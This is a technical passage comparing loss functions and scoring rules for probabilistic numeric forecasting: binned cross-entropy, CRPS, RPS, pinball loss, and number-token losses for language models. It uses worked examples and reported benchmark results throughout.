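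If the head predicts each cumulative probability separately, the predictions may contradict each other, for example by giving a 60% chance of 3 or less but a 55% chance of 4 or less. Computing the cumulative probabilities by adding up ordinary bin probabilities prevents this. A different design goes through the bins in order, predicting the chance that the value is in each bin given that it wasn't in an earlier one, and stops at the correct bin. By the chain rule, the losses for these predictions add up to the logarithmic score of the correct bin, so the total again doesn't depend on distance.

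Smoothed labels account for distance by changing the target while keeping cross-entropy as the loss. Instead of putting a 1 on the true bin, the target spreads probability over nearby bins, usually in the shape of a normal curve. If the curve's standard deviation is 0.75 bin widths, an outcome in the middle of a bin gives that bin 49.5%, each neighbour 23% and the next two 2.2% each. Cross-entropy is smallest when the prediction equals the average target, so the optimal prediction is a blurred version of the true distribution. Even if that outcome were certain, the optimal prediction would give its bin only 49.5%. The blur matters less when the bins are narrow relative to the spread of outcomes. It raises a true standard deviation of one bin width to 1.25 bin widths, but raises one of five bin widths only to 5.06. With few examples, the blur can help by filling gaps between observed values.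 Developers can also smooth the targets of digit tokens in the same way.

### Quantiles and the pinball loss

A quantile head reports values instead of probabilities. For the level q, the pinball loss of a reported value v is

q(y − v) if the outcome y is at or above v, and (1 − q)(v − y) if it is below.

At the 90% level (q = 0.9), the loss is 9 when the outcome is 10 units above the reported value v and 1 when it is 10 units below. Raising v slightly increases the loss by 1 − q per unit if the outcome is below v and reduces it by q per unit if the outcome is above. For a continuous quantity, the expected increase and decrease balance when the outcome has probability q of falling below v, which makes v the q-quantile.

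Averaging the loss over all levels between 0 and 1 gives half the CRPS. For the forecast of 1, 2 or 3 goals and an outcome of 2, levels below 0.3 contribute 0.045 to the average, levels above 0.7 contribute the same amount, and levels in between contribute nothing. The average is therefore 0.09, and doubling it gives 0.18, which matches the RPS calculated earlier.

Real models use a limited number of quantile levels. Moirai 2.0, a time-series model from Salesforce, uses nine, from 0.1 to 0.9. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) describes Moirai 2.0's loss as a discrete approximation to the CRPS, minimized by the true distribution. Every other distribution with the same nine quantiles also minimizes it. The loss would be the same whether the top 10% of the probability sat just above the predicted 0.9 quantile or a thousand times higher.

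| Loss | Distance-sensitive | Best report in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Binned cross-entropy | No | True bin probabilities |
| Cross-entropy on smoothed labels | Through the labels | Blurred version of the truth |
| Plain earth mover's distance | Yes | All probability on the median bin |
| RPS | Yes | True bin probabilities |
| Cross-entropy at each threshold | Yes | True bin probabilities |
| Pinball loss at chosen levels | Yes | True quantiles at those levels |

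### Fine-tuning one tabular model on many scores

The most direct comparison of training scores comes from tabular foundation models. These networks receive a table of examples with known answers as part of their input, and predict the answer for a new row without changing their weights. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of one such model, RealTabPFN-2.5, which predicts a histogram, each with a different loss. The losses included the CRPS, energy scores with exponents β other than 1, squared error, and the continuous ranked logarithmic score (CRLS), which extends the cumulative-threshold loss to a continuous quantity.

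The exponent β determines how much one large error counts compared with several small ones. For example, one model's point forecasts might all be wrong by 0.1, while another's are exact except on a fifteenth of the inputs, where they are wrong by 2. With β = 0.2, the second model does better, with an average score of 0.08 against the first model's 0.63. With β = 2, the second model does worse, with 0.27 against 0.01.

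Landsgesell and colleagues found that the copy trained on a given score was often not the best on that score. The copy trained with β = 0.5 was among the best at every β used for grading, while copies trained with larger values were not reliably the best at their own β. Tuning on squared error lowered the root-mean-square error by only about 1% on average.

*ScoringBench*, from the same three researchers, ranks models on 101 data sets from fields such as finance, physics and engineering. Each model had at most 2,400 training rows per test, with five-fold cross-validation. The table gives the average rank among 51 models in September 2026, where lower is better. The interval score is another name for the Winkler score.

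| Loss used for fine-tuning RealTabPFN-2.5 | Rank on CRPS | Rank on 90% interval score |
|---|---|---|
| CRLS | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| Energy score, β = 0.5 | 12.6 | 13.6 |
| CRPS | 12.7 | 13.7 |
| Squared error | 14.8 | 15.9 |
| 90% interval score | 19.7 | 15.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| No fine-tuning | 18.2 | 17.8 |

The copy tuned on the CRPS had a worse CRPS than the copy tuned on the CRLS, and the copy tuned on the interval score had a worse interval score than several others. The interval score depends only on the two ends of one interval, so the model may learn little from each example about the rest of the distribution. The CRLS uses every threshold and keeps a strong gradient when the model gives the true value almost no probability, which may explain why the copy tuned on it did better. Landsgesell and colleagues did not separate these possible causes from the effects of training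 length, model capacity and settings, and they recommend tuning the choice of training score like any other setting.

Distance-sensitive losses ranked better than cross-entropy, but this result calls for caution because both measures in the table are themselves distance-sensitive. TabPFN models are also pretrained with binned cross-entropy, so further training with it may have added little. Even squared error, which ignores the forecast's spread, produced a better CRPS rank than cross-entropy.

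The scores themselves differ very little. The median CRPS over the data sets was 0.377 for the CRLS copy and 0.378 for the untuned model, and the effect sizes are negligible by the benchmark's classification. With this many models, a gap must be roughly eight ranks to be significant in the benchmark's test, and the CRLS copy's lead over the untuned one was slightly smaller than that. However, the ordering stayed the same when the researchers changed the amount of data.

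Differences between models matter more than the choice of loss. EXAONE Tabular, which predicts quantiles, and TabPFN-3, from the family that predicts bins, led on the CRPS with ranks of 8.72 and 8.73. A version of XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, ranked 39.0. Correcting the intervals afterwards was no substitute for a good model. TabICLv2, another quantile model, ranked 14.1 on the CRPS by itself but 32.0 after a conformal method used past errors to reset its distribution.

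### Time-series models that changed their loss

Time-series foundation models have largely moved to predicting quantiles, which seems to support distance-sensitive training. The first version of Moirai predicted the parameters of a mixture of probability distributions and was trained by maximum likelihood. *Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) switched to nine quantiles and the pinball loss, and also changed the architecture and the data. To measure how much the switch to quantiles contributed, the paper tested a series of intermediate versions on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 forecasting tasks. The scores below are relative to a naive forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier. MASE is a scaled absolute error for single-number forecasts.

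| Version, each adding to the one above | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai 1.0 small | 0.946 | 0.650 |
| Architecture that predicts each part from earlier ones | 0.929 | 0.647 |
| New training data | 0.850 | 0.580 |
| Quantiles and pinball loss | 0.744 | 0.553 |
| Several quantiles fed back in for later steps | 0.736 | 0.533 |
| Moirai 2.0, with three further changes | 0.728 | 0.516 |

The new loss and output lowered the MASE by 12.5%, more than any other step, but the CRPS by only 4.7%. The new data lowered the CRPS by 10.3%. Oddly, a loss that trains the whole distribution helped the single-number forecast most, possibly because the pinball loss at the 50% level is half the absolute error and so trains the median directly.

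This step changed both the loss and the output format, and the old format, a mixture of curves, already took distance into account. Liu and colleagues say that likelihood training can make the variance collapse or explode and that outliers can destabilise its gradients. Steadier training alone may therefore explain the gain, without the loss's sensitivity to distance. The new model also had the advantage of training on the test measure, since the benchmark computes its CRPS from pinball losses.

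Amazon's Chronos models switched from bins to quantiles, but they provide less evidence for quantiles than that switch suggests. The first Chronos, from 2024, sorted scaled values into bins and learned them as tokens with cross-entropy. Its successor, Chronos-Bolt, predicted quantiles instead, and Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Chronos-2*, kept them and increased their number to 21. Chronos-2 improved on the naive forecast by 51.4% on GIFT-Eval, compared with 42.6% for Chronos-Bolt. Both use quantiles, so the gain must come from something else, such as the new model's ability to learn from related series. The 2025 paper also tests a smaller model, one trained only on synthetic data and one without the final training on long histories, but none with a different loss. A later paper, also titled *Chronos-2* (2026), reports that the model had the best calibration in 23 of 24 comparisons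 with other models that predict extreme quantiles, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the loss either.

### Smoothed bins in reinforcement learning

Evidence from 2024 seemed to favour cross-entropy in reinforcement learning. Many reinforcement learning systems learn a value function, which predicts the total future reward after an action, usually by minimising squared error on a single output. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) replaced this loss with cross-entropy over bins and used the probability-weighted mean of the bins as the prediction.

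Their most successful version used the smoothed labels described above, which Imani and White proposed in 2018. Another used "two-hot" labels, which divide the probability between the two nearest bin centres so that the mean equals the target. For a target of 3.2, the label puts 0.8 on 3 and 0.2 on 4. A third version used a 2017 method that learns the distribution of future rewards instead of only their mean.

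Training with smoothed bins outperformed training with squared error by about 30% on Atari games with one type of large network, by 67% on a robotic manipulation task, and by 40% for a language model playing the word game Wordle. When one network learned many Atari games, performance was 1.8 to 2.1 times as high with smoothed bins. In chess without search, the reported improvement was 70%, measured by the gap to Stockfish, the engine that served as teacher.

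These results don't show that cross-entropy is better than the CRPS. They compare cross-entropy with squared error, whose optimum is only the mean, and the smoothed labels already encoded numeric distance. The systems also used only the mean of the predicted distribution. Blurring, the method's main fault for forecasting, hardly moves the mean, so it didn't hurt their results.

Farebrother and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the peculiarities of value learning, where the targets are noisy and keep changing because the system computes them from its own earlier predictions. A forecaster trained on recorded outcomes also has noisy targets, but they stay fixed. Even so, in forecasting too, a loss with well-behaved gradients can beat one that looks more natural for numbers. Bins are not always the best output for cross-entropy, though, since Song and Bahri's histogram head later did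 worse than their digit decoders.

### The football dispute

If the choice of training score has little effect, the score used to select a model may matter more. Football researchers have argued over whether distance-sensitive scores help identify the better forecaster. A match has three ordered outcomes, since a draw lies between a home win and an away win. In 2012 Constantinou and Fenton argued that a score should respect this order, and the ranked probability score (RPS) became perhaps the most popular score in the field.

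Wheatcroft disputes Constantinou and Fenton's argument, which rests on five invented matches. Each match has a known result and two forecasts, one of which they consider better. In the fourth match, which the home side wins, both forecasts give a home win 60%. Forecast α gives a draw 25% and an away win 15%, while forecast β gives a draw 15% and an away win 25%. Constantinou and Fenton prefer α because it puts more of the remaining probability on a draw, which is closer to a home win than an away win is. α also gets the better RPS.

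In the fifth match, α gives 57%, 33% and 10% to a home win, a draw and an away win, and β gives 60%, 20% and 20%. The home side wins again. The RPS gives α the better score, although β gave the actual result more probability. Constantinou and Fenton defend α with the example of a gambler who bets against an away win, for whom α's 90% forecast of that bet winning would be more useful than β's 80%.

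Wheatcroft again objects that a single result can't show which forecast is better. In the fourth match, both forecasts gave a home win the same chance, so a home win isn't evidence for either. Likewise, in the gambler's case, one home win doesn't show whether the chance of avoiding an away win was 80% or 90%.

A fairer test assumes that one of the two forecasts is true, repeats the match many times and counts how many repetitions a score needs to put the true forecast ahead with 95% probability. A normal approximation gives these numbers:

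| Match and true forecast | Logarithmic score | RPS |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth, α true | 106 | 138 |
| Fourth, β true | 106 | 203 |
| Fifth, α true | 78 | 71 |
| Fifth, β true | 81 | 100 |

The gap in the fourth match arises because the logarithmic score compares the number of draws with the number of away wins, which is where the forecasts differ. The RPS depends only on whether away wins make up more or less than 20% of the results. It gives α the same credit for a home win as for a draw, so it loses information.

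In the fifth match, the RPS is slightly faster if α is true and slower if β is. A classical result about likelihoods shows that when one of two forecasts is exactly right, and each is equally likely to be, no selection rule makes fewer mistakes on average than choosing the forecast with the better total logarithmic score. Wheatcroft's two simulation experiments were consistent with this result. The logarithmic score identified the perfect forecasts faster than the RPS or the Brier score, both in the five matches and with probabilities from bookmakers' odds.

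The result applies only if a perfect forecast is among the candidates. The two scores may rank imperfect forecasts differently, so a practical compromise is to report both, as *A Probabilistic Model for Predicting Shot Success in Football* (2021) does for match results.

### Choosing bins, range and tails

Bins suit quantities whose distributions may have several humps or sharp spikes, and they allow the logarithmic score. Quantiles need no fixed range, so they are easier to use when the size of the answer is hard to predict.

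Bins should be narrow compared with the real uncertainty, but wide enough to contain training examples. For smoothed labels, Farebrother and colleagues recommend tuning the ratio of smoothing width to bin width, and use 0.75 by default. At that ratio, bins a fifth as wide as the typical standard deviation make the forecast only about 1% too wide. Their systems needed only the mean, so anyone who needs the spread should also test a smaller ratio.

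Cross-entropy values from different grids are not directly comparable. Splitting every bin in half raises the loss by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, even if the underlying forecast is the same. Adding the logarithm of the bin's width to the loss corrects for this.

Unequal bins also change what the RPS measures. Suppose the bins for a company's revenue end at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 million dollars. The plain RPS counts each boundary equally, so it measures distance roughly on a logarithmic scale. Weighting each squared gap by the distance between thresholds approximates the CRPS in dollars, but the largest companies then dominate the loss. Both versions are strictly proper for the bin probabilities, so the choice depends on which errors the user cares about.

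The bins should extend past the expected values at both ends. If the top bin collects everything above 1,000, the loss is the same for 1,001 and a million, and any mean or CRPS computed from the forecast depends on the value assigned to that bin. Smoothed labels are also biased near the edges, because software has to cut off the part of the curve that falls outside the range. With the default smoothing, when an outcome is exactly on the boundary, the target's mean is about 0.6 bin widths inside it. Leaving three smoothing widths beyond the largest expected value prevents most of this.

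Rescaling lets one head predict quantities of very different sizes. Ansari and colleagues subtract the mean of the series' history, divide by its standard deviation and then apply the inverse hyperbolic sine. This function is roughly linear near zero and roughly logarithmic farther out, so values 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 standard deviations from the mean become 0.9, 3.0, 5.3 and 7.6. Each quantile of the transformed values is the transform of the original quantile, so the true quantiles remain the optimum after conversion back. But the loss no longer equals the pinball loss in the original units, because extreme errors count for much less.

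When a question has no such history, a developer can set the scale from similar questions or have the model write its own bins as part of the answer. With the second option, the developer trains the model by rewarding the distribution it states.

The outermost quantile levels limit how much of the distribution a forecast can describe. Nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 give at most an 80% interval. Chronos-2 has 19 evenly spaced levels from 0.05 to 0.95 and adds 0.01 and 0.99, which widens the interval to 98%. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) notes that users can interpolate the percentiles in between. Beyond the outermost levels, users have to assume a shape for the tail. Adding more extreme levels helps only if there is enough data to train them. Among 1,000 outcomes, about ten lie above a correct 99% quantile and only about one above a correct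 99.9% quantile.

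## Adding numeric distance to the loss on number tokens

A number-token loss changes only how training scores digits, so the model needs no extra output layer and can still write a number anywhere in a sentence. Most such losses add a penalty, weighted by λ, to the cross-entropy wherever the next token in the training text is a digit.

Let pⱼ be the probability the model assigns to digit j at one position, y the digit that occurred, and qⱼ the true probability of digit j given the text so far. The papers that propose these losses mostly cover the case where y is the only right answer. A forecaster also needs to know which p minimizes the average loss when y is drawn from q.

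### Squared error of the mean

Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, proposed two forms of Number Token Loss (NTL). One averages the digits, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the squared error of the result:

(y − Σ j pⱼ)².

As with the energy score at β = 2, only the mean of the forecast matters, so every distribution with the right mean gets the same score. Zausinger and colleagues point out that if the true digit is certain to be 4, a forecast of 50% on 0 and 50% on 8 gets a perfect score. Adding cross-entropy makes the true distribution the only optimum, whatever the weight, because it minimises both terms.

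Regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT) uses the squared error without cross-entropy. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, apply it to complete numbers on a grid, such as the ratings 1 to 5:

(y − Σ v p(v))²,

where v runs over the grid. They prove that the best RAFT prediction equals the true mean even if the grid contains only the smallest and largest possible values. This is convenient for point forecasts, but it also shows how little the loss demands of the probabilities. For a product with an average rating of 4.2 stars, 80% on five stars and 20% on one star is as good as the real distribution of ratings. A user should treat the output of a RAFT model as a single number.

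Lukasik and colleagues also give a theoretical argument against cross-entropy. They consider values from 0 to N and show that, for any ε up to 0.5, a model's distribution can be within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from the true distribution while its mean is wrong by at least N√ε/4. With N = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is an error of at least 25. They prove that such cases exist, but not that training often produces them.

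### The Wasserstein form rewards false certainty

The other form of NTL, which Zausinger and colleagues prefer, is the Wasserstein distance, another name for the earth mover's distance. When the target is a single digit, it is the average distance between the model's digits and the true one:

Σ pⱼ |y − j|.

This removes the false optimum at 0 and 8, because each of those digits is 4 away from the truth and the errors no longer cancel. But it has a different fault when the digit is uncertain. Let dⱼ = Σ qᵢ |i − j| be the expected distance from digit j to the outcome. The expected loss is then

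Σ pⱼ dⱼ,

which is linear in the probabilities. As with the plain earth mover's distance on bins, the best forecast therefore puts 100% on the median, the digit with the smallest d.

Cross-entropy prevents complete certainty but doesn't remove the pull towards it. The expected loss of the two together is

−Σ qⱼ ln pⱼ + λ Σ pⱼ dⱼ.

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one digit to another must leave the total unchanged. This makes −qⱼ/pⱼ + λdⱼ the same number for every digit with a positive true probability. Calling that number −μ gives

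pⱼ = qⱼ / (μ + λdⱼ),

with μ chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. Digits far from the likely outcomes have a larger d, so they end up with less than their true probability.

For example, the last digit of next year's government revenue in dollars is about equally likely to be any of the ten digits. The expected distance from the true digit is 4.5 for 0 and 9, but 2.5 for 4 and 5. Zausinger and colleagues use a default weight of 0.3, and the table shows the best forecast under two of the weights they tried.

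| Digit | Truth | λ = 0.3 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 9 | 10% | 7.1% | 2.3% |
| 1 or 8 | 10% | 8.6% | 3.6% |
| 2 or 7 | 10% | 10.2% | 6.3% |
| 3 or 6 | 10% | 11.6% | 12.6% |
| 4 or 5 | 10% | 12.5% | 25.3% |

The bias is worst for values far from the most likely one. If the true probabilities are 90% for 3 and 10% for 4, the best forecast at λ = 0.3 gives 4 a probability of 8.2%. If the other 10% is on 9 instead, the best forecast gives 9 only 4.2%. More data won't correct this, because the biased forecast minimizes the loss.

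The repair is to subtract half the expected distance between two independent draws from the forecast:

Σ pⱼ |y − j| − ½ Σ Σ pᵢpⱼ |i − j|.

This is the RPS of the digit, so only the true distribution minimizes the expected loss, with or without cross-entropy. It involves 100 pairs of digits, which adds negligible computation compared with running the model.

### Blurred labels, kernels and entropy

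Gaussian soft labels are the smoothed labels used on bins, applied to digits. The target is

sⱼ ∝ exp(−(j − y)² / 2σ²),

and the loss is −Σ sⱼ ln pⱼ. The optimum is again a blurred version of q. Zausinger and colleagues got their best results with σ = 0.5, which gives the true digit 79% and each neighbour 11%. The blur is much more damaging on digits than on narrow bins. If the answer to a question is 555 without any doubt, a model that matched these targets would write 4 or 6 in the hundreds place 21% of the time.

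DIST² Loss adds soft labels to ordinary cross-entropy instead of replacing it. In Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models*, the loss is

−ln p_y + α Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ/pⱼ), with sⱼ ∝ exp(−d(j, y)/τ),

where d is a chosen distance, such as the squared difference. Its optimum is a weighted average of the truth and its blurred version, (q + αs̄)/(1 + α), where s̄ is the average soft label. With the default α = 0.1, τ = 1 and squared distance, a certain digit away from the ends of the scale gets 96%.

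Chung and colleagues derive the soft label from reinforcement learning. It is the distribution that maximises the average of −d, plus τ times the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Wasserstein NTL has no entropy term, so when it is used without cross-entropy, its best forecast puts all the probability on a single digit. The extra spread in DIST² Loss depends on τ, which the developer chooses, not on how uncertain the outcome is.

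Smooth MMD takes its name from the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Zuo and colleagues start from the error at each digit, rⱼ, which is pⱼ − 1 for the digit that occurred and pⱼ for the others. The main term is

Σ Σ Kᵢⱼ rᵢrⱼ, with Kᵢⱼ = exp(−(i − j)² / 2σ²).

A smaller term, proportional to Σ Σ Kᵢⱼ(rᵢ − rⱼ)², penalizes very different errors on neighbouring digits. Zuo and colleagues show that the total is zero only when the model gives the target digit 100% probability. When the target digit is uncertain, averaging over y gives the same expression with p − q in place of r, plus a constant, because both terms are quadratic in the errors. Since K is positive definite for distinct digits, this expression is smallest only at p = q, so Smooth MMD is strictly proper.

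The main term is the Brier score if K is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and the RPS if Kᵢⱼ = −½|i − j|. With the default σ = 2, Smooth MMD is between the two. Its main term is 0.24 for a confident answer that is wrong by 1, 1.73 for one wrong by 4, and 2.00 for one wrong by 9, so it hardly distinguishes between large errors.

Digit Entropy Loss (DEL) drops numeric distance. Zheng and colleagues object that digits often serve as symbols, as in addresses and serial numbers, and that the internal representations of digits in Qwen2.5-7B show only a weak numerical order. Their penalty is

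α Σ pⱼBⱼ,

where Bⱼ is the cross-entropy of a separate yes-or-no forecast that the digit is j, computed from the same logit. The penalty encourages concentrated forecasts but ties them to the correct digit. Its optimum with cross-entropy has no simple formula, but numerical examples show only slight sharpening at the weights that Zheng and colleagues used.

The next table compares the losses on one digit whose true distribution puts 70% on 3 and 30% on 9. Each loss uses its default settings (for DEL, the larger of the two values of α) and includes cross-entropy unless stated otherwise.

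| Loss | Best forecast for 3 and 9 |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 70% and 30% |
| Squared NTL | 70% and 30% |
| RAFT, without cross-entropy | Any forecast with a mean of 4.8 |
| Wasserstein NTL | 81% and 19% |
| RPS | 70% and 30% |
| Gaussian labels, replacing cross-entropy | 55% and 26%, the rest on neighbours |
| DIST² Loss | 67% and 29%, the rest on neighbours |
| Smooth MMD | 70% and 30% |
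| DEL | 70.5% and 29.5% |

### Distance between digits and distance between numbers

If each token is scored with a strictly proper scoring rule, the expected loss is lowest when the model predicts the true distribution over complete numbers. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, give the argument for text in general. If the model predicts the true conditional probabilities for every token, the product of those predictions is the true probability of the complete text. Squared NTL combined with cross-entropy, the RPS and Smooth MMD all keep this guarantee when applied digit by digit.

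Distance doesn't carry over in the same way. Suppose the true value is 200 and a model assigns 90% probability to it and 10% to one other number. The table compares Wasserstein NTL, summed over the three digits, with the model's expected absolute error.

| Number with the other 10% | Sum of digit losses | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 199 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 201 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 209 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
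| 290 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 |

If the true number is 200, the loss is the same for 100 as for 199, because both go wrong at the first digit, with a 1 instead of a 2. Training then supplies the correct 2, so the loss doesn't depend on how the model would have continued after a 1. The loss is nine times as large for 209 as for 100, because the last digit of 209 is off by 9 and the first digit of 100 is off by only 1, even though 100 is much farther from 200.

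The per-digit pull towards the median can also distort the shape of a forecast. Suppose every whole number from 195 to 204 is equally likely. Wasserstein NTL at λ = 0.3 doesn't change the best probabilities for the first digit, but it shifts probability towards the middle of each half, 195–199 and 200–204. The forecast that minimises the expected loss gives 11.2% each to 197 and 202 and 8.9% each to 199 and 200, although the true probability of every number is 10%.

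Place weights are a partial remedy. Multiplying the digit losses by 100, 10 and 1 would correct the last two rows of the table, but it would give the 199 forecast a loss of 10 as well. Developers use much flatter weights than these. For three-digit whole numbers, the weights are 5, 3 and 1 in DEL and 1.44, 1.2 and 1 in Numerical Token Integrity Loss (NTIL).

NTIL comes from Fei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models*. It adds two terms for the complete number to the weighted Wasserstein loss on its digits:

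Σ wₜ Wₜ + 0.2 |X − Y| / max(X, Y) + 0.2 ln(max(X, Y) / min(X, Y)).

Wₜ is the Wasserstein loss of digit t, wₜ is its place weight, Y is the true number, and X is a number built from the model's most likely digits. A smooth approximation to picking the most likely digit lets the optimiser calculate gradients. The first extra term measures relative error. It is 0.90 when the model predicts 1 and the true number is 10, and 0.99 when the true number is 100, so it barely separates those errors. The second measures the difference in orders of magnitude and rises from 2.3 to 4.6 for the same two errors.

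These terms treat 199 and 200 as close, which the digit losses can't do reliably. But they score a single number rather than a distribution. The logarithmic term is smallest on average when the prediction is the median, and the relative term is also smallest at a single value. Neither rewards spread, so NTIL, like the Wasserstein loss, encourages false certainty.

Multi-digit tokens avoid the boundary problem within a token, but they make the weight λ harder to set. Suppose a tokenizer has one token for each number up to 999, and a quantity is 100 with probability 70% and 400 with probability 30%. Under Wasserstein NTL at λ = 0.3, the forecast that minimises the loss gives 400 a probability of only 0.8%, because the two tokens are 300 apart instead of a few units. Zausinger and colleagues warn that a single token with a large value can dominate the loss and may destabilise training. They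 recommend splitting numbers into single digits, or compressing the distances if that isn't possible.

A loss could also use the distribution over complete numbers. RAFT does this on a small grid, and Yan and colleagues do it for the CRPS with thresholds on the digit tree. Zausinger and colleagues suggest a number-level loss as a possible next step for NTL.

### Accuracy on questions with one right answer

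Most tests of these losses use arithmetic, word problems, clock faces or charts. Each question has one correct answer, so all the losses that include ordinary cross-entropy, apart from DIST² Loss, have the same optimum. Any difference between them comes from how they affect training and from what the model does on new questions.

Zausinger and colleagues trained T5, an older Google language model with 220 million parameters, on more than 25 million mathematical questions. On test questions of the same types, the model got 64% exactly right when trained with cross-entropy alone, 72% with squared NTL added and 75% with Wasserstein NTL added. On harder questions outside the training range, it got 37% right with cross-entropy alone and 43% with either form of NTL. NTL also raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter version on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 13.5% to 17.7%. It did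 not change scores on a reading-comprehension task.

In a smaller experiment on integer arithmetic, Wasserstein NTL reached 44%, 43%, 43% and 41% accuracy with the weight λ set to 0.15, 0.3, 0.8 and 2, compared with 34% for cross-entropy. Accuracy therefore varied little with λ. But when a digit is uncertain, raising λ from 0.3 to 2 would change the forecast with the lowest expected loss from mildly to grossly overconfident. Tuning λ on arithmetic would not reveal this problem.

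NTL's gains were less reliable when Zuo and colleagues compared several losses on newer models. The table shows their arithmetic results, with accuracy first and mean absolute error second.

| Model | Number tokens | Cross-entropy | Wasserstein NTL | Smooth MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Single digits | 43.4%, 3.38 | 44.8%, 3.56 | 45.9%, 3.25 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Single digits | 51.8%, 2.62 | 52.1%, 2.92 | 53.8%, 2.66 |
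| SmolLM3 3B | Up to three digits | 61.9%, 2.07 | 60.0%, 2.36 | 64.1%, 1.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | Up to three digits | 70.0%, 1.28 | 67.0%, 1.66 | 72.0%, 1.16 |

NTL raised accuracy on the two models with single-digit tokens and lowered it on the two with longer tokens. The same split appeared on GSM8K, where NTL lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 55.7% to 48.1%. This fits the warning about large token values, although the models differ in other ways too. NTL also increased the mean absolute error on all four models, even though it is designed to keep wrong answers close to the truth. This may be because distance between digits is a poor measure of distance between numbers.

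Zheng and colleagues found something similar on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B. They measured the error on a logarithmic scale so that a few huge answers would not dominate. The error was 0.72 for cross-entropy, 0.78 for NTL, 0.77 for DIST² Loss and 0.63 for DEL, which doesn't use distance. Over seven mathematical benchmarks, DEL without its place weights averaged 55.1% accuracy, and adding NTL's distances to it reduced this to 54.3%.

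Fei and colleagues report their largest gains on reading clocks. NTIL raised the accuracy of Yi-VL, a model that accepts images, from 76.2% to 87.4%, while accuracy with the plain Wasserstein loss was 75.1%. On arithmetic, NTIL added 2.1 percentage points for Qwen2.5 1.5B and nothing for Llama 3 8B. The number-level terms also slow training. Zuo and colleagues timed a training step on the Qwen model at 322 milliseconds with cross-entropy, 333 with Smooth MMD, 358 with NTL and 929 with NTIL.

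DIST² Loss helped most when training examples were scarce. In robot manipulation, it raised the success rate from 49.6% to 53.9% with about 1,000 examples, but only from 88.5% to 89.5% with 100,000. The gain should shrink in this way if distance makes up for missing data.

### How much of the gain comes from distance?

A new loss can help for reasons other than numeric distance. For example, it may put more weight on number tokens or change the size of the gradients. The cleanest control keeps the form of the loss but scrambles the distances.

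Zuo and colleagues ran this control on Qwen models, using only the main term of Smooth MMD. In one version they randomly reassigned the digits' values, so the loss might treat 3 and 8 as neighbours. In another they used a random kernel unrelated to numeric values.

| Loss | GSM8K | Arithmetic | Clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 55.0% | 51.8% | 46.4% |
| Random kernel added | 55.7% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
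| Shuffled distances added | 56.2% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| True distances added | 57.2% | 52.4% | 68.6% |

True distances gave the best results on every task, but the shuffled version achieved 97% of the gain on clocks and a little over half on GSM8K. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the method benefits from true numeric proximity. The ranking supports this, but proximity accounts for only a small part of the improvement on clocks, which was the most impressive.

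A control experiment by Chung and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They fine-tuned a small Llama model to infer a straight line from three points and predict a fourth. The model's mean absolute error was 0.113 with cross-entropy and 0.092 with DIST² Loss. Replacing the distance-based labels with ordinary label smoothing, which spreads a little probability over the other options regardless of distance, gave 0.099. Label smoothing therefore gave two thirds of the improvement over cross-entropy. The remaining difference of 0.007 is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.017 over ten random seeds.

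Shao and colleagues' 2024 experiments remove numbers from the problem altogether. They trained language models with two scores that are non-local but not distance-sensitive. One was the Brier score, and the other was the spherical score,

p_y / √(Σ pⱼ²),

where higher is better. Both are strictly proper. Computing them over every possible text is impossible, so the researchers applied them to each token, with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

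When translation and summarisation models were trained from scratch, those using the logarithmic score learned fastest and ended with the best results, followed by those using the spherical score and then the Brier score. The researchers suggest that differences in gradients early in training may be one reason. A calculation supports this. If a new model gives equal probability to 32,000 tokens, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit has a magnitude of about 1 for the logarithmic score, 0.006 for the spherical score and 0.00006 for the Brier score. Optimisers rescale gradients, which reduces the disadvantage of the spherical and Brier scores but may not remove it.

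The order changed when the models had already been trained with cross-entropy. Switching to the Brier score for the last part of training raised English-to-German translation quality from 27.6 to 28.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Using the Brier score to teach LLaMA-7B to follow instructions raised BLEU from 25.4 to 29.2 on another English-to-German test. The smaller model's logarithmic score got considerably worse as its Brier score and translations improved, although the two scores have the same optimum.

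These experiments don't test numeric forecasts, but they show that a new score that doesn't use distance can still improve a fine-tuned model. To attribute an improvement to distance, a developer should therefore also compare against the Brier score on number tokens or Smooth MMD with shuffled distances.

### Uncertain targets and calibration

A few of the experiments have uncertain targets, because people disagree about ratings. Zausinger and colleagues used a data set of jokes rated for how funny they were. On T5 with 60 million parameters, NTL reduced the root-mean-square error from 2.01 to 1.81, about the same error as a numeric output layer trained with squared error. This doesn't show that the model's distribution improved, because a loss that moves probability towards the median can reduce the error of a single answer while making the spread too narrow.

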